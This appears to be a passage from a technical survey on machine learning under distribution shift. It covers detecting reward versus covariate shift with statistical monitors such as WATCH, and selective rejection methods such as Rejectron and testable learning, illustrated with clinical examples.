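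Up to logarithmic factors, the final classifier's error matches the best possible worst-case guarantee with all n_Q labels. With high probability, the procedure requests no labels while n_Q is below a constant times n_P^(d/(d+γ)). With γ = 0 and 8,000 records, that threshold is about 8,000 target contexts. In the clinic where patients become scarcer towards age 90, the threshold is about 20, but new labels only start to improve the rate at about 220. The procedure may therefore request labels it doesn't need, and Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a method that doesn't know the problem's parameters can do better.

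All of this relies on covariate shift. A source record counts as a good neighbour even if its label is out of date.

### Telling reward shift from covariate shift

To find out-of-date records, the operator has to compare new outcomes with old predictions. The residual is the observed reward minus the predicted reward. In a cell with plenty of old data, covariate shift leaves the average residual near zero, while reward shift moves it away from zero.

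In the earlier example, resistance cut drug A's cure rate for 27-year-olds from 66% to 22%. The average over 20 new patients would typically fall short by 44 percentage points, about four times its standard error. A drop of 4 points is much harder to detect, because the old average has a standard error of about 2 points, which new patients don't reduce. In a cell with four old patients, a large residual could just mean that the prediction was poor.

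Residuals exist only for arms the system plays, so they would miss an improvement in a drug the system has stopped choosing. They also can't distinguish a change in how well a drug works from a change in something the clinic doesn't record, such as severity.

An operator who checks the average after every patient will eventually see an alarming one by chance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) limits the risk of such false alarms with a form of betting. For each new case, the monitor computes p, the share of residuals in a reference set that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each p before seeing it. A bet on small values, for example, multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when nothing has changed. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100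 is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. But if a shift pushes every new residual into the largest half of the reference set, this bet takes the stake past 100 after about 21 cases.

To avoid alarms over harmless covariate shift, WATCH gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor looks only at the contexts. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the combination with simulated data on sepsis risk by age:

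| Example | Contexts have changed | Outcomes remain surprising | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, whom the old data cover well | yes | no | mild covariate shift, no alarm |
| A new strain that is severe in children | no | yes | reward shift |
| Patients much older than before | yes | yes | covariate shift too severe to correct |

The third pattern could also arise if both kinds of shift happened at once. The method needs outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive, and its limit on false alarms depends on having the right weights.

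Monitoring contexts alone is quicker but shows less. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that tests for covariate shift can have little power when there are many features. They also assume that the relationship between features and outcomes has not changed, which usually requires a separate test to verify.

A goodness-of-fit test instead checks whether a given reward function fits the target population. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (Hou and Xia, 2026) presents a test that uses only source outcomes. It weights each source record by the density ratio, caps the largest weights so that a few records can't dominate, and constructs a set of functions that should contain the true one. The test rejects any candidate outside that set. Distance within the set depends on the target population, which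 can matter a great deal. For example, if a model's predictions are off by 0.2 for patients over 76 and exact for everyone else, its mean squared error is 50 times as large on nursing-home patients (0.04) as on the clinic's previous patients (0.0008).

Hou and Xia assume that rewards given the context are unchanged and that the density ratio is known, so their test can't detect reward shift by itself. It can still help locate a problem. If source outcomes support a model on the new population but new outcomes in well-covered cells contradict it, the rewards have probably changed.

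### Refusing individual cases

A system that has to answer every query can't be guaranteed to make few mistakes on contexts unlike any it has seen. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the system decline some queries. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives n labelled examples from P and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution Q.

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled examples.
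2. Look for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.

This holds because the true rule also agrees with h on the labelled examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting rejected ones, the true rule would be a candidate in step 2 and the search would continue.

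For a class of VC dimension v, ε can be set to order √(v/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability, Rejectron then rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs from P, and accepts but misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from Q. For a single age threshold at 95% confidence, ε is 10% with 8,000 examples and 1.1% with a million. With 20 features and linear boundaries, ε is about 5% with a million examples. A lower bound shows that the √(v/n) rate is unavoidable, whereas learning without a shift achieves about v/n.

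No method can guarantee few rejections on Q, because some populations are wholly unfamiliar. But if the density ratio is at most b, the share of inputs rejected under Q is at most b times the share rejected under P. For the nursing-home contract, with b = 50 and a million records, this bound still allows Rejectron to reject up to 54% of patients.

A version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the test inputs after seeing h. An adversary who finds one input that h misclassifies can submit it thousands of times, which defeats any method that decides what to reject before seeing the test inputs. Rejectron can detect this cluster because it uses the test inputs to decide what to reject. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of the algorithm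 achieved high accuracy while rejecting mostly capitals.

Rejectron relies on strict assumptions that the true rule stays the same and belongs to a known class, and that test inputs come in a large batch. If the best rule in the class errs on a share η of both populations, no algorithm can in general keep errors and rejections below the order of √η. The clinic's outcomes are so random that η would be at least 0.3 for predicting recovery, too high for a useful guarantee. Code that either passes its tests or fails fits the assumptions better. Rejectron also has to find the best-fitting rule in the class repeatedly, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes.

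*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) avoids that search by assuming that training contexts follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its algorithm looks for polynomials that take large values far more often on test inputs than on training inputs, and rejects the inputs responsible. For several classes of rules, this is exponentially faster than earlier methods. The error guarantee remains weak when even the best rule is imperfect. If that rule errs on 1% of each population and the system may reject 10% of training inputs, the guarantee allows errors on about 21% of test inputs. Allowing the system to reject half of the training inputs lowers this to 5%.

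### Accepting or refusing a whole population

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner makes a single decision about the entire test population. It either rejects the population or accepts it and supplies a rule with an error of at most ε. It must accept, with high probability, if the test contexts have the same distribution as the training contexts.

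One method compares the moments of the training and test data, which are averages of products of features, such as age² or age × weight. If all moments up to degree k match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and uses its sign as the rule. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match to a high enough degree, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the test data. The method makes no assumption about the test contexts, but it needs a well-behaved training distribution. With 20 features, there are about 10,600 moments up to degree 4 and 30 million up to degree 10.

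The guarantee permits many false alarms. If the earlier patients are spread evenly across all ages and the new ones are all over 55, every new patient has many earlier patients of similar age, but the moment test rejects the new group because the average age has changed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also study a tolerant version, which must accept populations that are close in total variation.

A system can pass the test even when rewards have shifted. Suppose a drug used to be safe up to age 70 and is now safe only up to 60, while patients still come evenly from ages 20 to 90. The contexts match, so the learner accepts and returns the old threshold, which is wrong for 14% of patients. The guarantees account for this with a term λ, the lowest sum of errors on the two populations that any single rule can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of order λ is unavoidable, and λ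 generally can't be estimated without labels from the test population.

Stavropoulos (2026) tightens the rest of the guarantee in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. If the best rule errs on 5% of cases and nothing shifts, λ is 10%, and the standard guarantee adds another 5% for imperfect training labels, which his version removes. He also proves that, for a broad family of algorithms, the computing time for flat boundaries with p Gaussian features grows at least as fast as p^(c/ε), where ε is the excess error and c is some constant. At that rate, halving ε squares the time.

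*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to networks with one hidden layer, in polynomial time, but modern deployed networks have many more.

Assumptions about the training contexts are hard to avoid. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that without such assumptions, refusing whole populations is computationally as hard as refusing individual cases. A learner that rejects a population has found a way to distinguish it from the training data, and an algorithm can combine many such distinctions to work out which individual inputs to reject. Both tasks are therefore believed to be intractable even for flat boundaries.

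The same paper shows how to avoid this problem if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their correct answers before it sees the test population. A developer of coding agents could get such answers by writing new problems and running tests on the solutions. A clinic can't, because it has no way to produce a patient with a particular age and blood count.
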